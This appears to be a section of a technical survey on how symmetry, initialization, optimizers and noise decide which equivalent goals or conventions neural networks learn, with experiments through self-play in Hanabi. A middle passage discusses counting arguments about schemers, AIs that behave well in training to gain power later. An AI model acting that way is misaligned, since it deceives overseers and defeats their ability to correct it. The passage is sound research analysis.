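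The hypothesis has a more basic limit as an account of goals, because choosing between two sets of weights related by a parameter symmetry cannot change what an agent does. In *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) also describe "contingent symmetries", which are changes to the weights that preserve everything the task has specified so far but may alter the function in other respects. Each independent requirement added to the task removes one such freedom and adds one direction in which the loss curves upward. The three authors prove this for weights that satisfy all the requirements exactly, under certain regularity conditions, and work out the symmetries in detail for linear networks.

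The two-cue model has this kind of freedom because training fixes only the sum w₁ + w₂, so moving weight from colour to shape does not change the loss. If the designer adds examples in which the colour indicates right, the shape indicates left and the correct answer is right, the network must also satisfy w₁ − w₂ = 1. The only solution is now w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the random start no longer affects which cue a fully trained agent follows.

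## When equivalent goals are equally likely

In the two-cue model, colour and shape have even odds if swapping them changes neither the training task nor the distribution of starting values. This argument doesn't require solving the training equations, so it also applies to networks whose equations nobody can solve, and it gives exact odds wherever its premises hold.

### A short proof

Take a relabelling of what an agent observes and does, such as a mirror reflection, and suppose that some change S of the agent's weights has the same effect. If the agent with weights θ turns left on seeing a scene, the agent with weights Sθ turns right on seeing the scene's mirror image. Let U stand for one step of training. The proof assumes that the starting weights θ₀ and their mirror image Sθ₀ have the same probability distribution, and that a training step respects the reflection:

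U(Sθ) = SU(θ).

Applying this equation n times gives Uⁿ(Sθ₀) = SUⁿ(θ₀), so a mirrored start leads to a mirrored agent. Because θ₀ and Sθ₀ have the same distribution, the trained weights Uⁿ(θ₀) have the same distribution as their own mirror image. If S turns every agent with goal A into one with goal B, and every agent with goal B into one with goal A, then

P(A) = P(B).

This is Chalmers's proof of Curie's principle with a probability distribution in place of a single state. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves a version for supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with known answers. It shows that relabelling the examples relabels the distribution of trained networks in the same way. If the data also look the same after the relabelling, equivalent outcomes are equally likely.

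When training uses random batches, U(Sθ) and SU(θ) need only have the same distribution, as Li and colleagues note. The argument also applies to reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect what it learns from. In a symmetric environment, the mirrored agent is as likely to have a mirrored experience as the original agent is to have the original one.

Goals A and B can be equally likely and each have less than a 50% chance. If 10% of runs produce an agent with neither goal, A and B each have a 45% chance. With ten interchangeable goals, each has a tenth of their combined probability.

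The proof also suggests a test for bias that needs only two training runs, whereas counting outcomes can take more than a thousand. An experimenter could train one network from θ₀ and another from Sθ₀, mirroring every batch and random draw in the second run. If the set-up is exactly symmetric, the two networks stay mirror images until rounding errors grow large enough to separate them, so an earlier separation reveals a bias.

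### Which relabellings qualify

Only some relabellings of the inputs correspond to a change of weights. If someone scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way, a fully connected network can compensate by rearranging its first-layer weights to match. A convolutional network cannot, because it applies the same small filters all over the image, and neighbouring pixels are no longer neighbours. But it can compensate for a left-right reflection by flipping each filter, if the filters have a symmetric shape.

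This indifference to relabelling can increase the number of examples a network needs. Li and colleagues describe a task with d input numbers that a convolutional network can learn from a fixed number of examples. A fully connected network that starts from Gaussian weights and trains by gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows as d², because its training treats all rotations of the inputs alike.

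Whether equivalent goals are equally likely also depends on the distribution of starting weights. In a fully connected network, if the goals differ by the sign of an input, the first-layer weights must be distributed symmetrically about zero. If they differ by a swap of two inputs, it is enough for the weights to be independent draws from the same distribution, but for a rotation of the inputs that distribution generally has to be Gaussian. The usual random initializations meet the first two conditions, so they favour neither left over right nor a red channel over a green one.

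The theorem gives no reason to expect equal odds when every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights. A language model's pretrained weights are shaped by human text, in which "left" and "right" occur in different phrases and at different frequencies. Swapping the two words would therefore give different weights, and no run starts from those swapped weights. All the runs inherit the same bias.

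### What the optimizer respects

Gradient descent preserves every rotation and reflection of weight space that leaves the loss unchanged, because the gradient turns with the weights. Adam, a very common optimizer, does not preserve all of them, because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. This makes the first step almost the same size for every weight with a nonzero gradient. For example, if there are two weights and the gradient is (1, 0), Adam's first step lies along the first axis. If the gradient turns by 30°, to (0.87, 0.5), both weights move equally far and the step turns by 45°.

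Swapping weights or flipping their signs does not cause this problem. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that combinations of swaps and sign flips are the only rotations and reflections that commute with Adam's updates for every sequence of gradients.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested the difference in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An attention head uses its "query" and "key" weights only through their product, so rotating both together leaves the model's function unchanged. Copies of a model that differed only by such a rotation stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent. Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. Singh found that momentum, Muon and Shampoo also keep such copies indistinguishable, while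 RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not.

For most pairs of mirror-image goals this makes no difference, since reflecting or swapping inputs usually amounts to swapping weights and flipping their signs. It does matter when the options form a continuous ring, as the possible directions do for the network with one hidden unit that has to copy two inputs. Gradient descent makes all directions equally likely, but Adam moves all four weights at about the same speed, so it ends close to a diagonal. The odds of a correct classifier and of each kind of failure still stay the same, because sign flips and swaps alone are enough to relate those outcomes.

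### Symmetric averages of asymmetric agents

If the distribution of trained networks is symmetric, so is the average of their outputs. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved this for infinitely wide networks whose training data include every rotated or reflected version of each example. An ensemble here is a set of networks trained from different initial weights, with their predictions averaged.

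In one experiment, ensembles of neural networks learned to predict the energy of a 5-by-5 grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid turns by 90°. On inputs unlike the training data, individual networks' predictions varied across the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy. The average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) removes the assumption of infinite width and allows for random batches. Its proof resembles the one above, but adds the condition that the architecture must not exclude the mirrored weights. To test this condition, Nordenfors and Flinth trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on randomly rotated handwritten digits. They then gave the ensembles photographs of animals and vehicles, and counted how many of each photograph's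 four rotations received the same prediction as the original. The average was 3.89 out of 4 with symmetric filters and 3.66 with asymmetric filters, which violate the condition. In this experiment, a slight violation of the premises seems to have caused only a modest asymmetry. The ensembles that began with asymmetric distributions also seemed to become more symmetric during training, which the theorem does not explain.

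*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) extends the result to networks that learn a probability distribution over weights in a single run. Under mild conditions, if that distribution starts out symmetric, gradient descent on symmetric data keeps it symmetric. The theorem does not guarantee that the symmetric state is stable, and the pitchfork shows that such a state can be unstable.

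The average of a group can be symmetric because its members have made opposite choices. If half of a set of robots would steer left around an oncoming robot and half would steer right by the same amount, their average course is straight ahead, which none of them would take and which is the only one of the three courses that ends in a collision.

### Goals that are only tied in training

Nothing in the proof applies to the cheese and the corner, because no symmetry relates them. Their odds can take any value.

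If training is deterministic, the probability of a goal is the probability that the initial weights fall in a basin that leads to it. The two-cue model again provides an example. Let each cue reach the output through a chain of three weights, and draw the starting values uniformly between zero and the same small maximum. The cue with the larger product of strength and starting value wins. If colour is s times as strong as shape, with s at least 1, it therefore wins with probability

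1 − 1/(2s).

That is 52% when colour is 5% stronger, 75% when it is twice as strong, and 95% when it is ten times as strong. In every case, both cues fit the training data perfectly.

Nobody can calculate the basins for realistic networks, but there is a popular conjecture about them. Mingard and colleagues (2021) argued that stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches of data) behaves approximately like drawing random networks and keeping only those that fit the training data. On this view, the odds of learning a function depend on how much of weight space produces it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think the exact version is probably false for real networks. They favour a weaker version, in which volume determines the odds of landing in one basin rather than another, but not the odds within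 a basin. They also found that overfitted networks, which did badly on new data, occupied smaller neighbourhoods in weight space.

The volumes involved are extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability of drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained language model Pythia-31M at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. If volume alone determined the odds, two behaviours whose exponents differed by one part in a million would have odds of 10³⁶⁰ to 1. Every seed would then lead to the same behaviour. (To compare two goals, one would have to add up the volumes of all the networks that pursue each of them, which is much harder.)

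The evidence for the conjecture is mixed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compare two earlier experiments that seem to contradict each other. In one, networks found by random guessing did worse on new data than networks trained by SGD, but the training sets had at most 32 examples. In the other, which used much more data, most of the volume belonged to networks that did about as well as those trained by SGD, or better.

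Pakman and colleagues estimated how many networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, and learned to classify small images from 30, 300 or 600 examples. The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the number of examples grew. So the number of networks that implement a solution may be a reasonable guide to whether training finds it when data are plentiful, while the optimizer has more influence when data are scarce. But extra examples that fit two goals equally well add no information about which one is correct, so it is unclear whether a choice between tied goals resembles the plentiful case or the scarce one.

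In Singh's experiments, the choice of optimizer affected which solution training reached. The task was to reconstruct a 40-by-40 matrix made of three patterns from too few measurements to determine it, so infinitely many matrices fitted the data. Gradient descent and Adam both reached practically zero training loss. At its best learning rate, gradient descent recovered the original matrix with a relative error below 0.3, while Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at every learning rate that fitted the data.

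Simple functions tend to occupy more volume in parameter space. Pakman and colleagues cite evidence that a random network's probability of computing a function falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's shortest description. If each extra bit halved the probability, a goal that took ten more bits to describe would be about 1,000 times less likely.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat an idealized learner as choosing the model that minimizes

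(bits to describe the model) + N × (excess bits to describe each answer),

where N is the number of examples. A complex cue that costs 500 more bits than a simple one but saves 0.1 bits per example takes over at N = 5,000. In tests with coloured digits, where a network could rely on the digit's shape, its colour or a watermark, the cues that networks used changed with the amount of data as the theory predicted.

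When training-equivalent goals predict the data equally well, the saving per example is zero, so the idealized learner selects the simpler goal for any number N of such examples. For this learner, the seed matters only if the two descriptions are equally long. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but a clear difference in simplicity is a good reason to expect most seeds to lead to the same goal.

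### Counting goals

A counting argument infers which goals an AI is likely to have from how many goals fit its training. Such arguments are prominent in the debate about schemers, AIs that would behave well during training in order to gain power later.

Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* considers an AI that understands it is in training but whose goal does not yet earn the maximum reward. SGD will tend to make whatever nearby change raises the reward. Very many goals could motivate scheming, since almost any sufficiently ambitious long-term goal gives a reason to seek power, so one of them is probably close to the AI's current goal. For example, an AI that wants gold coins during the current training episode might come to want gold coins over all time.

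Carlsmith finds this a fairly strong reason for concern but not a decisive one. SGD cannot jump to a new goal, so each small change toward it has to increase the reward, and it is unclear whether a gradual path to scheming exists. Earlier training may also have left the AI closer to the intended goal. An AI that collects round gold objects during the episode may need only a slight correction to collect gold coins during the episode.

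The argument infers distance from the number of goals, so it does not need all goals to be equally likely. But the number of goals may have little effect on distance. If goals were scattered at random in a 100-dimensional space, making one type 1,000 times as common would bring its nearest example only about 7% closer. Real goals are not scattered at random, and the AI's earlier training could easily matter more than such a small difference.

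Carlsmith also considers the possibility that the path doesn't matter, because enough training always leads to the type of AI that SGD favours most. Schemers could have simpler goals, but they would also have to spend effort working out when to cooperate, and either effect could outweigh the other.

The forum post *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that training puts no pressure on the goals of a sufficiently capable AI. An AI that wants paperclips would seek maximum reward during training, because otherwise training would change it and it would never get them. An AI with any other goal would do the same. The reward therefore doesn't depend on the goal, so its gradient with respect to the goal is zero. The post adds that even a good goal acquired earlier might not last, because later training may replace the machinery that pursued it.

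A zero gradient does not make all goals equally likely. The gradient is also zero along the line of solutions in the two-cue model, yet the cues' strengths and starting values determine which solution the network reaches. The gradient may not be exactly zero if some goals take more computation to turn into reward-seeking behaviour. The post's conclusion is weaker than its title suggests. A footnote allows for a bias toward goals with shorter descriptions and says that a different seed might change the goal unpredictably. "Random" here means that developers cannot choose the goal, which could be true even if every seed produced the same one.

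Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more general objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same style of reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers to 100 new yes-or-no questions. A flexible enough network could fit its training data and still give any of these sets, and about half the answers are wrong in nearly all of them. Trained networks regularly do far better than that, so the number of functions that fit the data is a poor guide to what training produces.

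Evan Hubinger, whose gold-coin example Carlsmith discusses, replied that one should count programs instead of functions and give shorter programs more weight. Counting this way does predict that networks generalize. A counting argument can still be made on this basis, but its conclusion then depends on whether schemers are simple, which cannot be established from a list of possible goals. Carlsmith's full report, *Scheming AIs*, also treats its main counting argument as a hazy reason to take scheming seriously and does not derive a probability from it. Read this way, the argument survives the objection but supports only a loose conclusion.

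Symmetry sometimes justifies calculating a goal's probability by counting the alternatives. Suppose an agent starts from random weights in a simple world with ten types of object. Each type has its own input channel, all ten always appear together, and collecting any of them earns the same reward. Swapping any two channels leaves the task, the distribution of initial weights and the update rule unchanged. If a trained agent pursues only one type, the chance that it is the one the designer intended is therefore exactly one in ten. Counting also works for left and right and for the nine equal levers, as long as the network and the distribution of its initial weights favour none of the options.

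The disputed arguments about scheming fall outside this class. Relabelling can't turn a goal about the current episode into a goal about all time, because the two require different planning and, outside training, different actions. Paperclips and staples are closer to being interchangeable, but they aren't interchangeable for an AI that has learned about both from human text.

Even perfect symmetry among the schemers' goals would not determine how likely scheming is. If a thousand such goals were interchangeable, each would have a thousandth of their total probability. That total could be 1% or 99%, and listing another thousand interchangeable goals would not by itself raise it.

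## How firmly the choice is fixed

Two goals may have equal odds at the start of a run, but the system then settles on one. How long it stays on that branch of the pitchfork depends on the height of the hump between the branches, the strength of the noise, and whether the landscape later changes.

### Barriers and switching times

In the pitchfork potential, the hump between the wells is r²/4 high. Noise of strength σ will carry the system over it sooner or later. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the standard formula for the mean time this takes, which grows exponentially with the ratio of the barrier to the noise. It also depends on how sharply the potential curves at the bottom of the well and at the top of the hump. For the pitchfork these curvatures are 2r and −r, so the mean time to switch branches is

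T ≈ (2π/(√2 r)) exp(r²/(2σ²)).

For r = 1, this gives roughly 33 units of time at σ = 0.5 and 1.2 million at σ = 0.2. The formula assumes the noise is weak compared with the barrier. At σ = 0.5 that is only roughly true, and the exact mean time is about 41.

Individual switching times vary widely. In the weak-noise limit, the probability that a system stays longer than s times the mean is e^(−s). At σ = 0.2, a system therefore has less than a 0.1% chance of switching within 1,000 time units. A system that has already stayed for a long time is no more likely to leave soon.

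A bias makes switching easier in one direction than in the other. With σ = 0.2 and h = 0.05, the system takes on average about 110,000 time units to leave the unfavoured branch and about 15 million to leave the favoured one. A system that took the unfavoured branch by chance will probably still be there after 10,000 units. Over hundreds of millions of units, it will spend more than 99% of its time on the favoured branch, whichever one it took first.

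A push strong enough to remove the well the system is in has a lasting effect. The system moves to the other well and stays there, even though the old well reappears when the push ends.

Lowering r also makes the system switch branches sooner. At σ = 0.2, halving r from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean switching time from 1.2 million units to roughly 200. The formula fails very close to the bifurcation, because it has r in the denominator and so predicts an infinite time at r = 0, where there is no barrier. *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles* (Berglund and Gentz, 2008) derives a correction for symmetric pitchforks.

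Once r is negative, the two branches have merged into a single well. Without noise, x shrinks toward zero but never changes sign, so the system returns to its old branch when r rises again. If there is noise, it soon outweighs what remains of the old choice. For example, if r drops from 1 to −1 for 10 units of time, a starting position of 1 shrinks to about 0.00003, while noise of strength 0.01 produces random displacements of about 0.007. The noise then effectively determines which branch the system takes when r rises again.

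Weight decay can do the same in training. If a designer raises it far enough, both weights of the two-weight network shrink to zero. When the designer lowers it again, the weights may grow back with the opposite signs.

The noise of SGD can also have the effect of lowering r, as Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stochastic Collapse*. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical updates from every batch, so the noise cannot separate them. Near such a symmetric state, the noise is proportional to the distance x from it:

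dx = rx dt + ζx dW.

The logarithm of x then drifts at the rate r − ζ²/2. If ζ² is greater than 2r, the system tends to return to the top of the hump, even though the loss slopes down on both sides. The strength ζ² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so training with a high learning rate can hold together two units that would separate at a lower rate. The paper reports that some hidden units in trained image classifiers had become copies of one another or had vanished.

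### Low-loss paths between trained networks

A network with many weights may have a path between equivalent solutions that avoids the loss barrier between them. In the two-weight network that ends with both weights at 0.8 or both at −0.8, any path between these solutions has to raise the loss by at least 0.2. If the network has a second hidden unit, rotating the two units into each other leads from one solution to the other without raising the loss.

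Large networks seem closer to the second case. Researchers have found curved paths of low loss between networks trained from different seeds, yet a network that has settled at one end rarely moves along such a path. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, attribute this to noise in training combined with the curvature of the loss.

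The path is like the floor of a level trough whose walls are steeper in the middle than at the ends. Noise constantly moves the network a little way up the walls. The network has less room where the walls are steeper, so it spends less time there. If the curvature in one direction is four times as high in the middle as at the ends, the middle of the trough is half as wide and the network is half as likely to be there. If the same is true in 100 independent directions, the network is 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely to be in the middle, though the floor is no higher there. Di Carlo and colleagues call this an entropic barrier.

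To test the idea, they trained image classifiers from different seeds and used an algorithm to find low-loss paths between them. The loss had no hump along these paths, but the curvature in every direction they measured rose sharply away from the ends. They then placed networks partway along a path and resumed training. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where this slightly raised the loss. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, which make the noise stronger.

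During these tests, the researchers moved each network back onto the path after every 15 steps, because otherwise it wandered off in other directions. The experiment therefore shows a force along the path, but it doesn't rule out a network reaching the other end by another route. Noise helps a system over a hump in the loss, but it also creates the force that keeps a network out of the middle of a level path.

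### When a run commits

Once a slowly swept system has crossed zero for the last time, its branch is settled, though it may not visibly move for a while. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced a way to look for a similar moment in training. They trained a network for a while, copied it, and finished training the two copies with the data in different random orders. They then measured the error of networks on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error does not rise along this line, the copies are linearly connected and, by this test, in the same basin.

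Copies of a network made at the very start of training usually ended up on opposite sides of a barrier in the loss, but copies made a little later did not. The change came after about 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16, two small image classifiers, and after 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3, which are larger and were trained on many more images. From then on, the order of the data did not affect which linearly connected region the network reached. Di Carlo and colleagues ran a similar test and found that copies made late enough to have no barrier in the loss between them still had one in the curvature.

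In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the random differences in data order as well, by slightly changing one of two copies of a network and then training both on the same batches. In a ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a large barrier between the finished networks. The same change 0.5% of the way through training led to a much lower barrier. Halfway through training, only very large changes, of about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, affected the barrier. A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, and a wider, shallower network both made training less sensitive at the start, but even together they did not remove the barriers.

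The barriers remained after Kwok and colleagues tried to match up the hidden units of the two copies, a step meant to remove any barrier that could arise just from the copies having the same units in a different order. The copies also differed in their internal responses to the same images. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might still lower the barriers.

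A run that starts from a pretrained network is much less sensitive, but more pretraining does not always help. On two of five language tasks, the checkpoint of the BERT language model with the most pretraining produced the highest barriers after fine-tuning. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo, a larger language model, more sensitive during fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

A single pitchfork would be much less sensitive. If its starting position has a standard deviation of s, moving the start by 0.0001s changes the branch in only about 0.004% of runs. Perhaps a network makes so many such choices at once that a few always start very near the boundary between branches.

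Another possibility is that the basins are riddled, meaning that every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead somewhere else. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, tested for this by measuring how the chance of a different outcome depends on the distance between two starts. Moving the starts ten times closer makes different outcomes ten times less likely in a pitchfork, but barely less likely in a riddled basin. They trained a network with two tanh units at a very high learning rate and had to bring the starts almost 10,000 times closer to halve the chance of a different outcome.

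They also trained a 12-layer classifier on handwritten digits, half of which had corrupted labels. Some units in its last hidden layer vanished during training, and Ly and Gong used the set of vanished units to identify the outcome. Changing the starting point by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows led to a different set in about 48% of cases. But networks trained from such close starting points gave different answers on only about 2.9% of inputs, and this share did not shrink as the starting points came closer together.

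Computers have limited precision, so tests on large networks can be consistent with riddling but cannot establish it. Lower learning rates made the outcomes reproducible, though training performance was usually somewhat worse. This fits the theory, because gradient flow that ends at strict minima cannot have riddled basins. Every starting point in the basin of a strict minimum has a small neighbourhood whose points all lead to the same minimum.

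### What training erases

A training run may settle early into one basin and still lose other traces of its starting point. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much a trained network's accuracy depends on the scale of its initial weights. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the scale from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard value. Their main experiments used ten seeds per setting and a low learning rate of 0.001.

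A ResNet-9 trained with ordinary SGD and a batch size of 128 classified more than 99% of its training images correctly at every scale of initial weights, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The table shows how much average test accuracy varied across scales under different training methods.

| Training method, batch size 128 | Spread in test accuracy (percentage points) |
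|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Muon | 4.0 |
| Standard tuned SGD recipe | 0.0 |

The tuned recipe combined a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images. It also had the highest accuracy, 94.2%, although Das and colleagues tested it only at the two extreme scales. The spread barely changed when they extended the low-learning-rate runs from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data, but they used only one seed for this check.

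The two-weight network shows why longer training may not help. Under gradient flow without weight decay, the imbalance a² − b² between the network's weights a and b stays constant, while weight decay of strength λ shrinks it as e^(−2λt). The shrinkage therefore depends on λ multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all steps, not on the number of passes through the data. In the ResNet-9, the spread was still 17.4 points when this product was about 0.94, but less than 1 point when it was about 4.7. In the two-weight network, the same values would leave 15% and 0.008% of the original imbalance. With Adam, the imbalance can shrink without weight decay, because Adam's updates do not conserve a² − b².

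These results do not show that training erases a choice between mirror-image solutions. Weight decay removes the imbalance in the two-weight network but leaves the network on the branch set by its initial weights. Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the initial weights, not the branch. They also averaged accuracy over the seeds before comparing scales, so the spread between scales could still have been zero if half of the seeds had led to one solution and half to an equally accurate mirror image.

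### Path dependence

Alignment researchers call a training process path-dependent if small changes to its details can substantially change how the finished model behaves, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Differences due to parameter symmetries do not count, because they do not affect behaviour. The term covers several properties, which correspond to different parts of the pitchfork picture.

| Property of training | Counterpart in a pitchfork |
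|---|---|
| Variance across runs: different seeds produce different behaviour | Runs end on different branches |
| Distinct clusters: models fall into separate groups with little in between | The branches are separate wells, not points on a ring |
| Stability of clusters: further training undoes a small change to the weights, but a large one moves the model to another group | Each branch has its own basin, with a barrier between them |
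| Predictability from mid-training: a half-trained model reveals which group the finished one will join | The run has already crossed the border between basins for the last time |

A process can have some of these properties without the others. When the equivalent solutions form a ring, runs vary but do not fall into clusters. When the barrier is low compared with the noise, there are two clusters, but the state halfway through a run poorly predicts where it will end.

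Path dependence would make early safety checks more useful. A developer might test a half-trained model for signs of deception while it is still simple enough to understand. If the model's goal is stable, the result probably holds for the finished model, and a correction made at that stage is likely to last. If later training rebuilds the parts that determine the goal, the early test is of little use. There is some evidence that individual features settle partway through training. For example, the early purity of sparse autoencoder features partly predicted their final purity. However, a goal may depend on many features, and later training on different data can make a stable goal unstable.

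The same property would make results less consistent between laboratories. Two laboratories could follow the same published recipe, differ in some minor detail of the code, and produce models with different goals. A safety test of one model would be weak evidence about the other. When the goals are training-equivalent, there is no reason to expect the difference to show up during training as a loss of ability, so the second laboratory could miss it.

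Some researchers doubt that path dependence is common. One argument is that training results replicate well, so the final model probably depends little on accidents. For example, language models of many sizes form induction heads, attention heads that help to continue a repeated sequence, at around the same point in training. This is good evidence that training reliably produces some abilities, but weaker evidence about goals, because two models with the same abilities can still act differently where their training left the right behaviour open. Showing that a process has no path dependence would require comparing models on practically every kind of input.

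Others object to asking whether machine learning in general is path-dependent, because the answer probably differs from one training process to another, and developers can partly choose how path-dependent training is. Das and colleagues' results support this for one kind of path dependence, since the same architecture and data gave a spread of 26.5 points under one training recipe and none under another.

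Reinforcement learning may be especially path-dependent, because a model's behaviour affects the data it learns from. Suppose a language model produces ten answers to a question, and the only two correct ones happen to use British spelling. Rewarding those answers also makes British spelling more common in the next batch. More of the correct answers will then use it, and further rewards may reinforce it until the model hardly ever uses American spelling, even though the reward never depended on spelling.

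## Self-play agents and their incompatible conventions

An arbitrary habit can reinforce itself when a model's behaviour affects its own training data, as with British spelling. The effect is stronger when two agents learn a cooperative task together, because each has to adapt to the other's habits. If several ways of cooperating are equivalent, the pair settles on one of them. This causes no problems until one of the agents has to work with a partner from another training run, which may have settled on a different one.

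### Self-play and cross-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which two players share one reward. In self-play, a single training run adjusts both players' policies, π₁ and π₂, together to maximize their expected reward J(π₁, π₂). In cross-play, the experimenter pairs the first player from one run with the second player from another, without letting them train together or agree on a strategy first.

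A task symmetry φ, which relabels states, observations and actions without changing the game, also turns any policy π into a relabelled policy φ(π). Relabelling both players in the same way leaves their score unchanged:

J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂).

But relabelling only one player can make the score J(π₁, φ(π₂)) far lower. Self-play never creates such a mismatched pair, so agents can score highly in self-play and still have this problem.

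The two-weight network has the same structure. It has two solutions, with both weights at 0.8 or both at −0.8. Either solution multiplies the input by 0.64, but a network with one weight from each would multiply it by −0.64.

The loss from incompatible conventions also requires the agents to share an interest. Treutlein and colleagues point out that self-play works well for chess, go and poker, because all optimal policies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable against an optimal opponent. But if self-play randomly teaches each pair of robots to avoid each other by swerving left or right, robots from separate runs will crash half the time.

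### The lever game

In the ten-lever game, two players receive a reward of 1 if they both pull the same one of nine levers, and 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. During training, the value of a lever is its reward multiplied by the chance that the partner also pulls it. Once a pair pulls one lever slightly more often than the others, that lever becomes more valuable, so the pair pulls it even more often. If neither the game nor the random initialization favours any of the nine, each is equally likely to become the pair's convention.

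Players from two separate runs therefore match with probability 1/9, and their average score is 0.11 instead of 1. Each pair always scores 1 or always scores 0, depending on whether the two runs settled on the same lever.

The tenth lever is the only one with its payoff, so players can find it without knowing how anyone has labelled the levers. Two strangers who both look for a unique option will score 0.9. Picking one of the other nine at random would earn them only 1/9 on average, so the tenth lever would be the better choice even if it paid 0.2. If all ten levers paid 1, strangers could do no better than 0.1 on average, so lowering one payoff raises what they can earn.

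Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, finds the tenth lever by maximizing the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the game's symmetries φ. In effect, each agent trains with a partner whose labels are shuffled at random in every episode. Pulling lever 3 then scores an average of 1/9, while pulling the tenth lever scores 0.9. In tests with 30 seeds, self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed with partners they hadn't trained with, whereas other-play agents scored 0.9 in both settings.

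### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They must play the cards in each of five colours in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a turn to give a hint identifying all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Three wrong plays end the game. Since the rules treat all colours alike, each of their 5! = 120 permutations is a symmetry of the game.

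Hints are scarce, so agents do better if they give them extra meanings. In one self-play pair, a hint about the fifth colour meant that the partner should discard its first card. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve models with each of four methods: SAD alone, SAD with other-play, SAD with an auxiliary task, and SAD with both. SAD is a reinforcement learning algorithm that was then among the best at Hanabi. In the auxiliary task, the network had to predict whether each card could be played or discarded.

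| Training method | Average score with own partner | Average score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, other-play and auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods perform almost equally well in self-play. Other-play raised the cross-play score by nearly 13 points, which suggests that incompatible colour codes were an important cause of failure. But the auxiliary task alone raised it by 15 points without relabelling any colours. Hu and colleagues think this task encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards. Using both methods raised the score by less than 20 points, so their gains overlap, and the table does not show what share of the failure is due to colour symmetry.

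Some conventions survive other-play because they treat all colours alike. For example, one agent used a hint about any colour to tell its partner to play its fifth card. Shuffling the colours does not change this rule, but another agent could not guess it. Such rules seem more common in larger networks. Other-play agents with the simplest architecture cooperated almost perfectly with one another, and cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated.

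The twelve models per method combined four architectures with three seeds, so only 2 of each model's 11 possible partners differed from it by seed alone. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the seed more cleanly in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They trained four agents per setting with independent PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, changing only the seed. At a conventional setting, two-player teams averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. Four-player teams averaged 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play.

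Differences in implementation may add little to the effect of the seed when agents are trained with other-play. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 implementations of other-play, with eight seeds each, in the cooperative game Yokai. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one.

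Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with a bot trained with other-play and the auxiliary task, and one with a leading self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3.

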